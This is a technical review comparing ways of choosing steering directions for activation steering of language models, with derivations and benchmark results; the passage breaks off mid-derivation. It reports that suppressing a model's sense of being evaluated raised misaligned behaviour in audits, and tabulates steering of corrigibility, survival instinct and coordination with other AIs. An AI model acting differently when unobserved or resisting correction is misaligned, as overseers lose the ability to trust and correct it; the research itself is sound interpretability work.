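# Choosing steering directions for activation steering of large language models: mean-difference, density-ratio and multi-step methods compared

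## What activation steering changes inside a model

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same. To get more truthful answers, for example, a researcher records the model's internal states on true and false answers, works out how they differ, and shifts the internal state towards the true side whenever the model writes. Researchers also call this activation engineering or representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, uses the latter term more broadly, to include some edits to weights.

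Anthropic reported that inhibiting Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being under evaluation modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in audits (system card, February 2026, quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). In June 2026, the company listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards that would limit Claude Fable 5's help with frontier model development (Willison 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). It later walked back this policy.

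Most of the difficulty in activation steering is in choosing the direction. Mean-difference methods subtract one average activation from another. Density-ratio methods derive the direction from an estimate of how much likelier an activation is under good behaviour than under bad. Multi-step methods recompute the direction over several small steps. Comparing these methods requires knowing what steering acts on inside the model.

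### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that comes up often below, has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers.

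Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the list instead of replacing it. This running vector, called the residual stream, passes from layer to layer, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Wehner and colleagues liken it to the intermediate memory of a program.

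An activation, written **a**, is the vector of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. Researchers can also record activations at other points, such as the output of a single attention head, but most steering acts on the residual stream. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that these numbers are opaque to a human reader. For example, a person can't look through 4,096 of them and find the ones that represent honesty. Steering usually doesn't require anyone to interpret the numbers, because it only needs to compare activations from two kinds of text.

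Editing the residual stream at a single middle layer can change a whole answer. The edit affects every later layer, since they all read from the same vector, and it also affects later tokens, which attend to the edited ones.

### One intervention from start to finish

The truthfulness experiments in *ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follow a typical procedure. It starts with contrastive data, meaning positive examples of wanted behaviour and negative examples of unwanted behaviour. Each example in these experiments is a question followed by an answer, which is true in the positive examples and false in the negative ones.

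Next, the experimenter runs every example through the model and saves the activation at one chosen layer, at the last token of the text. By that token, the model has processed the whole question and answer. Zhao and colleagues chose this position because the model would predict the next token from it, and their steering acts on newly generated tokens.

The experimenter now has two clouds of points, the positive and negative activations, in a space with one dimension for each number in an activation. The simplest way to compute a steering direction from them is to subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one.

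Then comes the steering itself. The model receives a new question and begins to answer. For each token it generates, the steering code intercepts the activation at the chosen layer and replaces it with

$$\tilde{a} = a + T \cdot v(a)$$

after which the remaining layers run as usual. T is the strength, which sets how far the activation moves. The term v(a) is the steering field, a rule that gives a direction for every activation. In the simplest methods the rule ignores its input and returns the same vector every time.

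Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and that the recorded ones average (1, 3, 0) on true answers and (1, −1, 3) on false ones. Subtracting gives (0, 4, −3). True answers go with a higher second number and a lower third number, and the first number makes no difference. This vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0, 0.8, −0.6). The model is now answering a new question and arrives at the chosen layer with a = (2, −1, 1). With T = 5 the update is

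$$\tilde{a} = (2, -1, 1) + 5 \cdot (0, 0.8, -0.6) = (2, 3, -2)$$

and the layers above carry on from (2, 3, −2).

With T = 10, the same activation would land at (2, 7, −5), far past the average for true answers. An activation already at that average, (1, 3, 0), would get the same push as any other, and T = 5 would move it to (1, 7, −3). Methods that let v depend on a are meant to improve on this.

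The units of T are also arbitrary. Without the division by 5, T = 1 would produce the same change, so strengths from different methods are not directly comparable. They are not comparable across models either. For their own method, which uses directions of length one, Zhao and colleagues set T between 20 and 23 for Falcon-7B but between 3 and 4 for Mistral-7B.

### The choices an experimenter has to make

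The steering direction is one of several settings that can change the result. The table lists the main settings and what Zhao and colleagues chose for each, because much of the evidence comparing methods comes from their experiments.

| Choice | Common options | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive data | Existing datasets, hand-written text or model-written text; matched pairs or unrelated examples | Existing datasets; answers to shared questions for truthfulness and helpfulness, separate sentences for toxicity |
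| Layer | One, several or all | One per model: 15 in Falcon-7B, 16 in Mistral-7B, 14 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Place in the layer | Residual stream, attention heads, MLP output | Residual stream |
| Tokens to record | Last token, the token holding the answer, an average over all tokens | Last token |
| Tokens to steer | Every new token, or only the last token of the prompt | Every new token |
| Direction | Mean difference, classifier weights, density-ratio gradient and others | Nine methods compared |
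| Strength | Fixed, or adjusted to the input | Tuned for their own method and two rivals; mostly the original papers' settings for the others |

The direction reflects every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, including unintended ones. Matched pairs help because when the same question appears once with a good answer and once with a bad one, its topic and wording cancel out in the subtraction. The format can still introduce an unintended difference. Some experimenters present each example as a choice between answers A and B and record the activation at the letter. Wehner and colleagues warn that the order of the answers must be random, because otherwise the direction would partly encode the letter.

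Several of the other settings have no agreed best value. Wehner and colleagues looked for evidence on which component to steer and which token to record, and rated both questions unclear. They found better support for steering at every generated token, because the effect of steering at a single token fades as the text goes on, although steering throughout reduces output quality more. Zhao and colleagues chose their layers by running the mean-difference method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), at different depths and keeping the layer where it scored best. Any bias this introduced into their comparison would be towards CAA.

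Steering strength confounds almost any comparison between steering directions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, split the effect of an intervention into preference, the model's tendency towards the target concept, and utility, its ability to produce coherent text that does the task. They measured both on one scale and found that stronger control raised preference and lowered utility across fine-tuning, lightweight weight adapters and activation edits. They explain this trade-off by proposing that strong steering moves activations out of the region from which the model can generate valid text. So if one method beats another on truthfulness alone, the reason may be a stronger intervention rather than a better direction.

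The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that distance along the direction represents the concept's intensity. It is the usual reason for expecting additive steering to work. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) grants that additive steering works well, but trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. If the same direction can have four different effects at four strengths, we can only judge whether it is good at a given strength. A fair test has to try each method over a range of strengths and measure both the improvement and the damage.

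### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the input and needs no access to the model's internals, but the extra tokens take up room in the context window and add computation to every request. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, which takes more resources up front and changes the model's behavior for everyone who uses it. Steering needs access to the internals and some contrastive data, but an operator can switch it on or off, or change its strength, from one request to the next.

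Steering can be equivalent to editing a model's weights. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a fixed vector to the output of an MLP layer is the same as changing that layer's bias, which is one of its weights. A direction that depends on the activation has no such equivalent, because a bias is constant.

Steering slows generation only slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured 114.8 tokens per second from unsteered Llama 3.1 8B and 114.6 with CAA, a difference within the noise. The relative slowdown is easier to see on serving software built for speed. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering framework called EasySteer on such software. To isolate the overhead, they added vectors of zeros to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which kept the output the same length. Steering one layer cut batch throughput by about 10 per cent on outputs of up to 128 tokens and by about 4 per cent on outputs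 of up to 2,048 tokens.

It is less clear whether steering works better than the alternatives. In a survey of published comparisons, Wehner and colleagues found that representation engineering controlled the target behaviour better than prompting in 18 of 25 cases, and better than fine-tuning in 18 of 26, with 3 ties. It also tended to harm general abilities less than fine-tuning did. These counts may overstate its advantage. Most come from papers that propose a steering method, as Wehner and colleagues caution, and some of the methods counted as representation engineering are close relatives of fine-tuning. On AxBench, a benchmark that tested several steering methods against prompting, prompting was better at steering towards concrete topics. In all four papers in the survey that combined steering with another method, the combination gave more control than either method alone.

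### Three sources of steering directions

Wehner and colleagues group methods for finding a direction into three families. One is *input reading*, the procedure described above, in which the experimenter feeds the model contrastive text, records its activations and computes a direction from the two sets. The model doesn't need to generate an answer, and the computation can be as simple as a subtraction.

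*Output optimisation* chooses a steering vector by its effect on the model's output. The experimenter adds a trial vector to the activations and scores the result, for instance by how much the vector raises the probability of a desired answer relative to an undesired one. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector to raise the score while the model's weights stay frozen. This method targets behaviour directly, but it needs a training loop and a reliable score.

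*Unsupervised feature learning* finds directions without starting from a chosen concept. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. Someone then labels each direction by inspecting the texts that trigger it. A sparse autoencoder can find directions for many concepts at once, but it needs far more data than methods that start from a chosen concept, and it may not find a direction for the concept of interest.

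There is little evidence on which family steers best. Papers on output optimisation usually report that it beats input reading, but papers on input reading seldom test it against output optimisation. Wehner and colleagues found two comparisons they considered unbiased. One favoured input reading for controlling the sentiment of text, and the other favoured output optimisation for controlling concrete topics. This report focuses mainly on input reading because mean differences, density ratios and most multi-step methods all start from the same two sets of recorded activations.

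### TruthfulQA, UltraFeedback and RealToxicityPrompts

Most of the numbers in later sections come from three benchmarks. Scoring details vary between papers. The versions below are from Zhao and colleagues, who ran them on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether humans and dinosaurs lived at the same time. One judge model decides whether each answer is true, and another decides whether it is informative, because a model could be perfectly truthful by declining to answer every question. True×Info multiplies the two rates. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B gave true answers 46.2 per cent of the time and informative answers 97.4 per cent of the time, so its True×Info was 45.0. The benchmark's original judges, two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, are no longer available. Zhao and colleagues used replacements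 built on Llama 2, so their scores may not be comparable with those in older papers. The contrastive data come from the same benchmark, with two-fold cross-validation to separate the test questions from those used to produce the direction.

UltraFeedback is a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and it serves here as a test of helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues took 10,000 pairs as contrastive data and tested on 500 prompts. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the steered and the unsteered answer to each prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the steered answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

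$$\text{Win} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{steered}} > s_i^{\text{unsteered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{steered}} = s_i^{\text{unsteered}})\right]$$

The unsteered model has a win rate of 50 per cent by definition. A slightly better answer counts as much as a far better one. With 500 prompts, a single run near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so a smaller difference between two methods may be due to chance.

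RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings for a model to continue. Zhao and colleagues used 500 toxic openings and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater, where lower scores are better. Their contrastive data were 5,000 toxic and 5,000 benign sentences from a public competition on detecting toxic comments. These sentences are not matched pairs, so a direction computed from them can also reflect differences in topic or style.

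A model can lower its toxicity score by writing nonsense, which perplexity is meant to detect. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, so garbled text scores higher than fluent text. Because repetitive text can also score low, Zhao and colleagues report Dist-n as well, the proportion of distinct word sequences of length n.

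## Fixed directions from mean differences, principal components and linear probes

The simplest steering fields are constant. Researchers mostly get the vector by subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one, taking the first principal component of paired differences, or using the weights of a linear classifier. These methods can give very different directions from the same recorded activations.

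### The mean difference

Let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the positive and negative activations of pair $i$, out of $N$ pairs, and let $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ be their difference. CAA steers with the average difference:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i$$

The method extends a simpler one from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which subtracted the activations of two prompts, one expressing a property such as love and the other its opposite. A direction from a single pair also includes any other differences between the prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise.

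Each of their pairs uses one question with two possible answers, A and B. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the positive example is the question followed by the letter of the consenting answer, and the negative example is the same question followed by the other letter. The experimenter records the residual stream at the letter, the only token that differs between the two texts. During generation, the steering code adds the vector, times a multiplier, at every position after the prompt.

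Pairing the examples does not change the vector, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The same calculation therefore works for unmatched examples.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with a multiplier of +1 and fell to 0.45 with −1. But adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on a single GPU.

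### Principal components of paired differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied it to activation differences, and later papers usually call this method RepE. The experimenter puts each text into a prompt that draws attention to the concept. The template in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks the model to consider the amount of a concept in the text and breaks off just before the answer. The experimenter then records the activations, pairs them, subtracts, and takes the first principal component:

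$$v_{\text{PCA}} = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(u \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference. Zou and colleagues used the result mainly for reading: the dot product of this vector with a new activation estimates how strongly the concept is present. They listed the mean difference and linear probes as alternatives.

The principal component has length one however far apart the classes are, so the experimenter has to choose the steering strength separately. Its sign is also arbitrary, because the same vector reversed defines the same axis. To choose the sign, Xu and colleagues' EasySteer framework projects both sets of activations onto the component and reverses it if the negative set has the higher average projection.

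### The weights of a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones. The usual choice is logistic regression, which models the probability that an activation is positive as

$$P(\text{positive} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ to fit the labels. The predicted probability rises fastest along $w$, so $w$ can serve as a steering direction.

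The method most associated with probes is ITI, from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. It acts on the outputs of individual attention heads. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), which proposes a variant, describes the data: questions joined to true or false answers, with activations recorded at the last token. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each head, ranked the heads by accuracy on validation data and kept the best K. During generation, each selected head's output $a_h$ becomes

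$$\tilde a_h = a_h + \alpha\, s_h\, \theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is the truthful direction for that head, $s_h$ is the standard deviation of activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The other heads stay as they were.

According to Panickssery and colleagues, Li and colleagues used probes to choose the heads for ITI, and moved activations along the line between the true and false means. Many papers instead describe ITI as steering along the probe's weights. If Panickssery and colleagues are right, the original ITI and CAA compute the direction the same way but apply it in different places. A benchmark result for "ITI" therefore needs checking, because it may come from steering with probe weights or with a mean difference applied to selected heads.

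### Why the directions can disagree

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and half the paired differences are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3). In every pair, the positive activation is higher by 1 in the first number. The mean difference, (1, 0), is this shared shift. PCA first subtracts this mean from each difference, which leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3). All the variance is in the second number, so the top principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the mean difference. The sign rule can't choose between (0, 1) and (0, −1), because the positive and negative activations have the same average in the second number.

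Subtracting the average difference discards the shared shift, and versions of RepE differ on whether to do it. For some of their targets, Zou and colleagues first reversed the sign of every other difference. This brings the average close to zero, so the shared shift counts towards the variance. Suppose the differences are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the reversals are spread evenly over both kinds. PCA then finds (1, 0). If 3 replaces 0.5, PCA finds (0, 1) even with the reversals, because the variation between pairs outweighs the shift.

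*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of RepE that keeps the shift in. In two examples, the three vocabulary words closest to the RepE direction were the same as those closest to the mean difference. So "RepE" can refer to a method nearly identical to CAA or unrelated to it, depending on whether one line of code removes the shift.

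A probe disagrees with the mean difference for another reason. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0), and that within each class the first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The second number has the same average in both classes, so on its own it says nothing about the class. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first number, and subtracting it cancels some of that noise. The score $a_1 - a_2$ has half the variance of $a_1$ and the same gap of 1 between the classes. The best linear classifier here therefore points along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the mean difference. The general formula is

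$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. When the noise is the same in every direction, the classifier and the mean difference agree.

Whether (1, −1) is also a good direction for steering is less clear. It improves detection by using the second number to correct for noise, but steering along it lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept on average. (Under suitable assumptions, both directions are also gradients of a log-density ratio.)

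### Which direction steers best

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for the mean difference on theoretical grounds. They ask which fixed vector $v$ brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, measured by the average squared error:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|a^+ - a^- - v\|^2$$

The gradient is $2v - 2\,\mathbb{E}[a^+ - a^-]$, which is zero only when $v$ is the mean difference. Since the error is convex in $v$, the mean difference minimizes it.

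In the two-number case above, the error without steering is 1 + 9 = 10. Adding the mean difference reduces it to 9. Adding the principal component at strength T raises it to 10 + T², so PCA steering at any nonzero strength is worse than no steering. By the theorem, the mean difference is the best constant push, but here it removes only a tenth of the error. The theorem also concerns distances between activations, and two activations equally far from the target could lead to quite different answers.

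Im and Li also explain how a probe can find the right direction with the wrong length. If training starts from zero weights with learning rate $\eta$, the first step of gradient descent gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{4}\,(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

If a logistic probe starts from zero weights and the classes are balanced, its first gradient step points exactly along the mean difference, but the length of that step depends on the learning rate. Later steps can turn the direction, and they change its length to fit the probe's predictions, which is unrelated to steering. The weights convert distances between activations into confidence. If every activation were ten times larger, the classes would be ten times further apart, but the weights giving the same predictions would be ten times smaller. Rescaling the direction to the standard deviation of the activations along it, as in ITI, fixes the units but doesn't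 recover the gap between the classes. For two tight clusters of equal size, the standard deviation along the line joining them is only about half the gap.

Im and Li tested the methods by applying each vector at the same point in the residual stream of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They use "ITI" to mean the probe's weights. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour, first with positive and then with negative steering. A good vector makes the first number high and the second low.

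| Behaviour | Mean difference (CAA) | PCA of differences (RepE) | Probe weights (ITI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69 / 14 | 47 / 24 | 42 / 21 |
| Corrigibility | 86 / 24 | 64 / 51 | 79 / 37 |
| One-boxing (a choice in decision theory) | 65 / 32 | 51 / 41 | 54 / 37 |
| Refusal | 88 / 23 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 49 |
| Self-awareness | 65 / 14 | 36 / 33 | 40 / 18 |
| Survival instinct | 62 / 22 | 55 / 34 | 43 / 34 |
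| Wealth seeking | 64 / 28 | 54 / 44 | 56 / 36 |

The mean difference performed best in every comparison. Im and Li attribute PCA's failure to its direction, because when they plotted the corrigibility activations, the positive and negative ones differed along a line almost perpendicular to the principal component. They attribute the probe's failure to its length, because its vector was much shorter than the mean difference, though the two directions looked similar.

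Steering strength may explain more of the results in this table than they acknowledge. They tuned a multiplier for each method, but only between 0.5 and 3. The principal component has length one, so PCA steering could move an activation by at most 3 units, while CAA could move it by up to three times the distance between the class means. The same limit applied to the probe vectors they considered too short. On refusal, reversing the PCA vector changed the probability by about one point, which would happen if the direction were useless or if the push were too small. Testing a wider range of multipliers would have distinguished between these explanations.

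Results on open-ended answers were more mixed. Im and Li computed new vectors, fixed the multiplier at +1 or −1, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. On corrigibility, the gap between positive and negative steering was 7.6 points for the probe and 2.3 for the mean difference. The probe also led on survival instinct and wealth seeking. The mean difference led on the other four behaviours, by less than half a point on two of them. If the probe vectors' only problem were that they were too short, they should have done worst in this test, because the multiplier was not tuned to compensate.

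On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer, CAA lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 44 points for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The probe raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. CAA's overall lead came from questions where the unsteered model preferred the other answer.

Xu and colleagues found an exception to CAA's lead over PCA. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.6 per cent unsteered, 56.8 with CAA, 56.7 with a probe and 62.7 with PCA. CAA scored slightly higher than PCA on open-ended questions, and on both kinds of question with a smaller Qwen model. EasySteer offers two versions of PCA, one of which keeps the shared shift, but the published scores are labelled only "PCA", which doesn't identify the version used.

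### How closely probes and mean differences agree

In larger and newer models, the probe and the mean difference often give almost the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions for compassion and honesty in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They had each model answer 50 training prompts under contrasting system prompts, such as instructions to report a mistake truthfully or to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response, computed both directions at every layer and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

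| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

These are averages over layers. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and 0.80 to about 37 degrees.

Herbster and colleagues attribute the low value to class overlap, because Qwen's honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate than those of the other models. When two classes barely overlap, a boundary perpendicular to the mean difference classifies almost everything correctly. When they overlap more, rotating the boundary improves accuracy, as in the example with correlated noise. Herbster and colleagues suggest that a probe may be the better choice in these harder cases. The cosine can't be used to test this, because it measures the angle between two directions and not how well either one steers.

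They also address the length problem by scaling the probe direction to length one and multiplying it by the gap between the class means along it, so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by one gap. But in their multi-turn conversations with Llama, they used a strength of 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion, both well beyond the length that Im and Li's theorem would recommend. The model's system prompt contained instructions to misbehave, which may call for stronger steering, but these strengths suggest that matching average activations is a poor guide to how far to steer.

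### When a fixed vector works

For some behaviours, every way of computing a fixed vector gives disappointing results. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the geometry of the activations in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives the fuller account. Braun computed CAA vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions. Braun measured success by the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the matching answer minus its score for the other answer.

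Steering helped on average, but it had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3 per cent to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each paired difference and the mean difference. Where it was high, steering had larger effects and fewer questions moved the wrong way. The other is separability: how far apart the two classes are along the steering direction, relative to their spread. Braun measured it with the discriminability index

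$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the average positions of the two classes along the direction, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. Both correlations were statistically significant across the 36 behaviours.

When paired differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their mean is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Because the differences within a behaviour had fairly similar lengths, a ratio of 2 implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5 between each difference and the mean, and a ratio of 4 implies roughly 0.25. In the two-number case above, the ratio is 3.2 and the cosine 0.32. So even for behaviours that steer well, the pairs are far from all differing by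 the same vector.

Braun tried seven training prompt formats, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and the answer letter, but none solved the problem. For the same behaviour, cosine similarities between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No format clearly beat the others, and steering moved 29 to 43 per cent of questions the wrong way, depending on the format. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard with the rest. Braun concludes that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly.

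The same experiment also weakens the case for relying on directional agreement. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the paired differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but steering became no more reliable. The instructions probably add a difference that every pair shares but that has little to do with how the model answers a question without instructions. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format but misleading for choosing between formats. All the test questions used the standard format with no instructions, which may have put the other formats at a disadvantage. The evidence is also correlational and comes from one older model.

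Both checks take little extra compute because they use activations that CAA has already recorded. About 150 pairs were enough to get a stable vector for most of the behaviours.

### Using covariance to remove unwanted differences

A mean difference can also fail because it includes unintended differences between the examples, such as their length or topic. Xenos and colleagues try to filter these out with Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which uses examples of other concepts. When the target is surprise, for instance, examples of other emotions show which directions vary for reasons unrelated to surprise.

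The method first averages the activations of each class $c$ to get $\mu_c$, and then averages those class means to get a grand mean $\mu_G$. The target class $t$ has the displacement $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$. With only two classes, this points the same way as CAA's mean difference. Next, the method computes a scatter matrix for each class, which records how far its activations lie from the grand mean in every direction:

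$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} (a_{c,i} - \mu_G)(a_{c,i} - \mu_G)^\top$$

It then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target:

$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal N_t} S_c$$

Here $\mathcal N_t$ is the set of other classes, and $r$ sets how heavily their scatter counts. The eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the target class is spread out or displaced and the others are not. The method keeps the top $k$ of them as the columns of a matrix $W$ and projects the displacement onto the space they span:

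$$v_t = W W^\top \delta_t$$

CCS still produces a single fixed vector, with no training loop. Unlike PCA steering, it takes its direction from the mean shift and uses covariance only to choose which parts of that shift to keep.

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six baselines on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Three baselines add a fixed vector: CAA, RepE and PCA on the target class alone. Of the other three, SEA projects activations, Linear-AcT maps one distribution of activations onto another, and Angular Steering rotates activations. The four benchmarks were TruthfulQA, AxBench, a test of the Big Five personality traits and a test of emotions. For the methods that add a vector, Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length and tried the same fractions for each method. This avoids the imbalance in Im and Li's comparison.

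CCS scored highest among the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its largest relative margins were on AxBench, which combines ratings for concept, relevance and fluency into a score from 0 to 2. CCS beat CAA on AxBench by 0.36 to 0.47 points, or 75 to 151 per cent. With Gemma 2 9B, CCS scored 0.84 and CAA 0.48. CCS had smaller relative leads over CAA on the other benchmarks with that model, scoring 92.2 against 84.8 on TruthfulQA, 82.4 against 77.2 on personality and 89.4 against 78.9 on emotion. The closest result was on personality with Llama 3.1 8B, where CCS scored 83.1 and Linear-AcT 82.9.

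Most of the gain over CAA came from the projection. Applying it to CAA's own vector raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points. A further experiment on ten AxBench concepts supports the explanation that the projection removes unwanted differences. Xenos and colleagues skewed the training data so that about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. The unprojected vector, the displacement from the grand mean, then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07 and scored 0.54. Deleting the topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.58 but required knowing every example's topic.

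Part of the margin comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept, while CAA's only tunable setting is its strength. With $k$ fixed at 32 and $r$ at 1, CCS still beat every baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench scores dropped by 0.14 to 0.19 points. CCS also needs labelled examples of other concepts, although 5 to 10 of these gave most of the benefit.

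In a blind study with 23 human raters, CCS won 58 to 67 per cent of its AxBench comparisons with each of three other steering methods and the unsteered model. Raters judged that its text expressed the concept more fully but was somewhat less fluent and relevant. A plain instruction in the prompt scored higher than CCS on AxBench, at 0.97 to 1.05 on the three models, but CCS did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks.

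## Steering directions as gradients of a density ratio

The mean difference and a probe's weights are both gradients of the log-density ratio under different assumptions about how activations are distributed, though they can point 45 degrees apart on the same activations. Writing them as gradients makes each method's assumptions explicit and suggests how to build a steering field that varies with the activation.

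### The log-density ratio

Let $p_+(a)$ be the density of positive activations at the point $a$, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and let $p_-(a)$ be the density of negative ones. The log-density ratio is

$$h(a) = \log p_+(a) - \log p_-(a)$$

The log density ratio $h(a)$ is zero where the two densities are equal and above zero where the positive density is higher. A value of 1.39, for example, means the positive density is four times the negative one. The gradient $\nabla h(a)$ points in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, so setting $v(a) = \nabla h(a)$ gives a steering field.

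Zhao and colleagues use this ratio to describe both CAA and probe steering. They call $h$ a barrier function, a term from control theory for a function that is positive in the wanted region and negative outside it. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues extend the description to methods that rotate activations in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026). They add that the description covers only the direction of a push, since each method has its own rule for the length.

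Nobody knows the true densities of a model's activations, so every method needs some model of them. The choice of model determines the direction.

### Three Gaussian cases

Suppose that both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, so that every number in an activation has variance 1 and varies independently of the others. Up to a constant, the log density is then minus half the squared distance to the class mean, which gives

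$$\nabla h(a) = -(a - \mu_+) + (a - \mu_-) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The activation cancels out, leaving exactly the mean difference that CAA adds. If the variance were $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, the gradient would be divided by $\sigma^2$ but would point the same way.

Now let the classes share a covariance matrix $S$, so that some directions vary more than others and the numbers can be correlated. The squared distance becomes $(a-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(a-\mu)$, and the same cancellation leaves

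$$\nabla h(a) = S^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

This is still a constant vector and gives the best linear classifier from the previous section. The classical method for finding it is linear discriminant analysis, which Braun compares with the mean difference. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks the mean difference in directions where activations vary a lot and enlarges it where they vary little. Its direction stays the same only if it lies along a principal axis of the clouds. *Genesis Steering* (2026) has a related result: if the class boundary is perpendicular to a principal axis and the data are symmetric about that axis, the mean difference is perpendicular to the boundary.

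With different covariances, the activation no longer cancels:

$$\nabla h(a) = S_-^{-1}(a - \mu_-) - S_+^{-1}(a - \mu_+)$$

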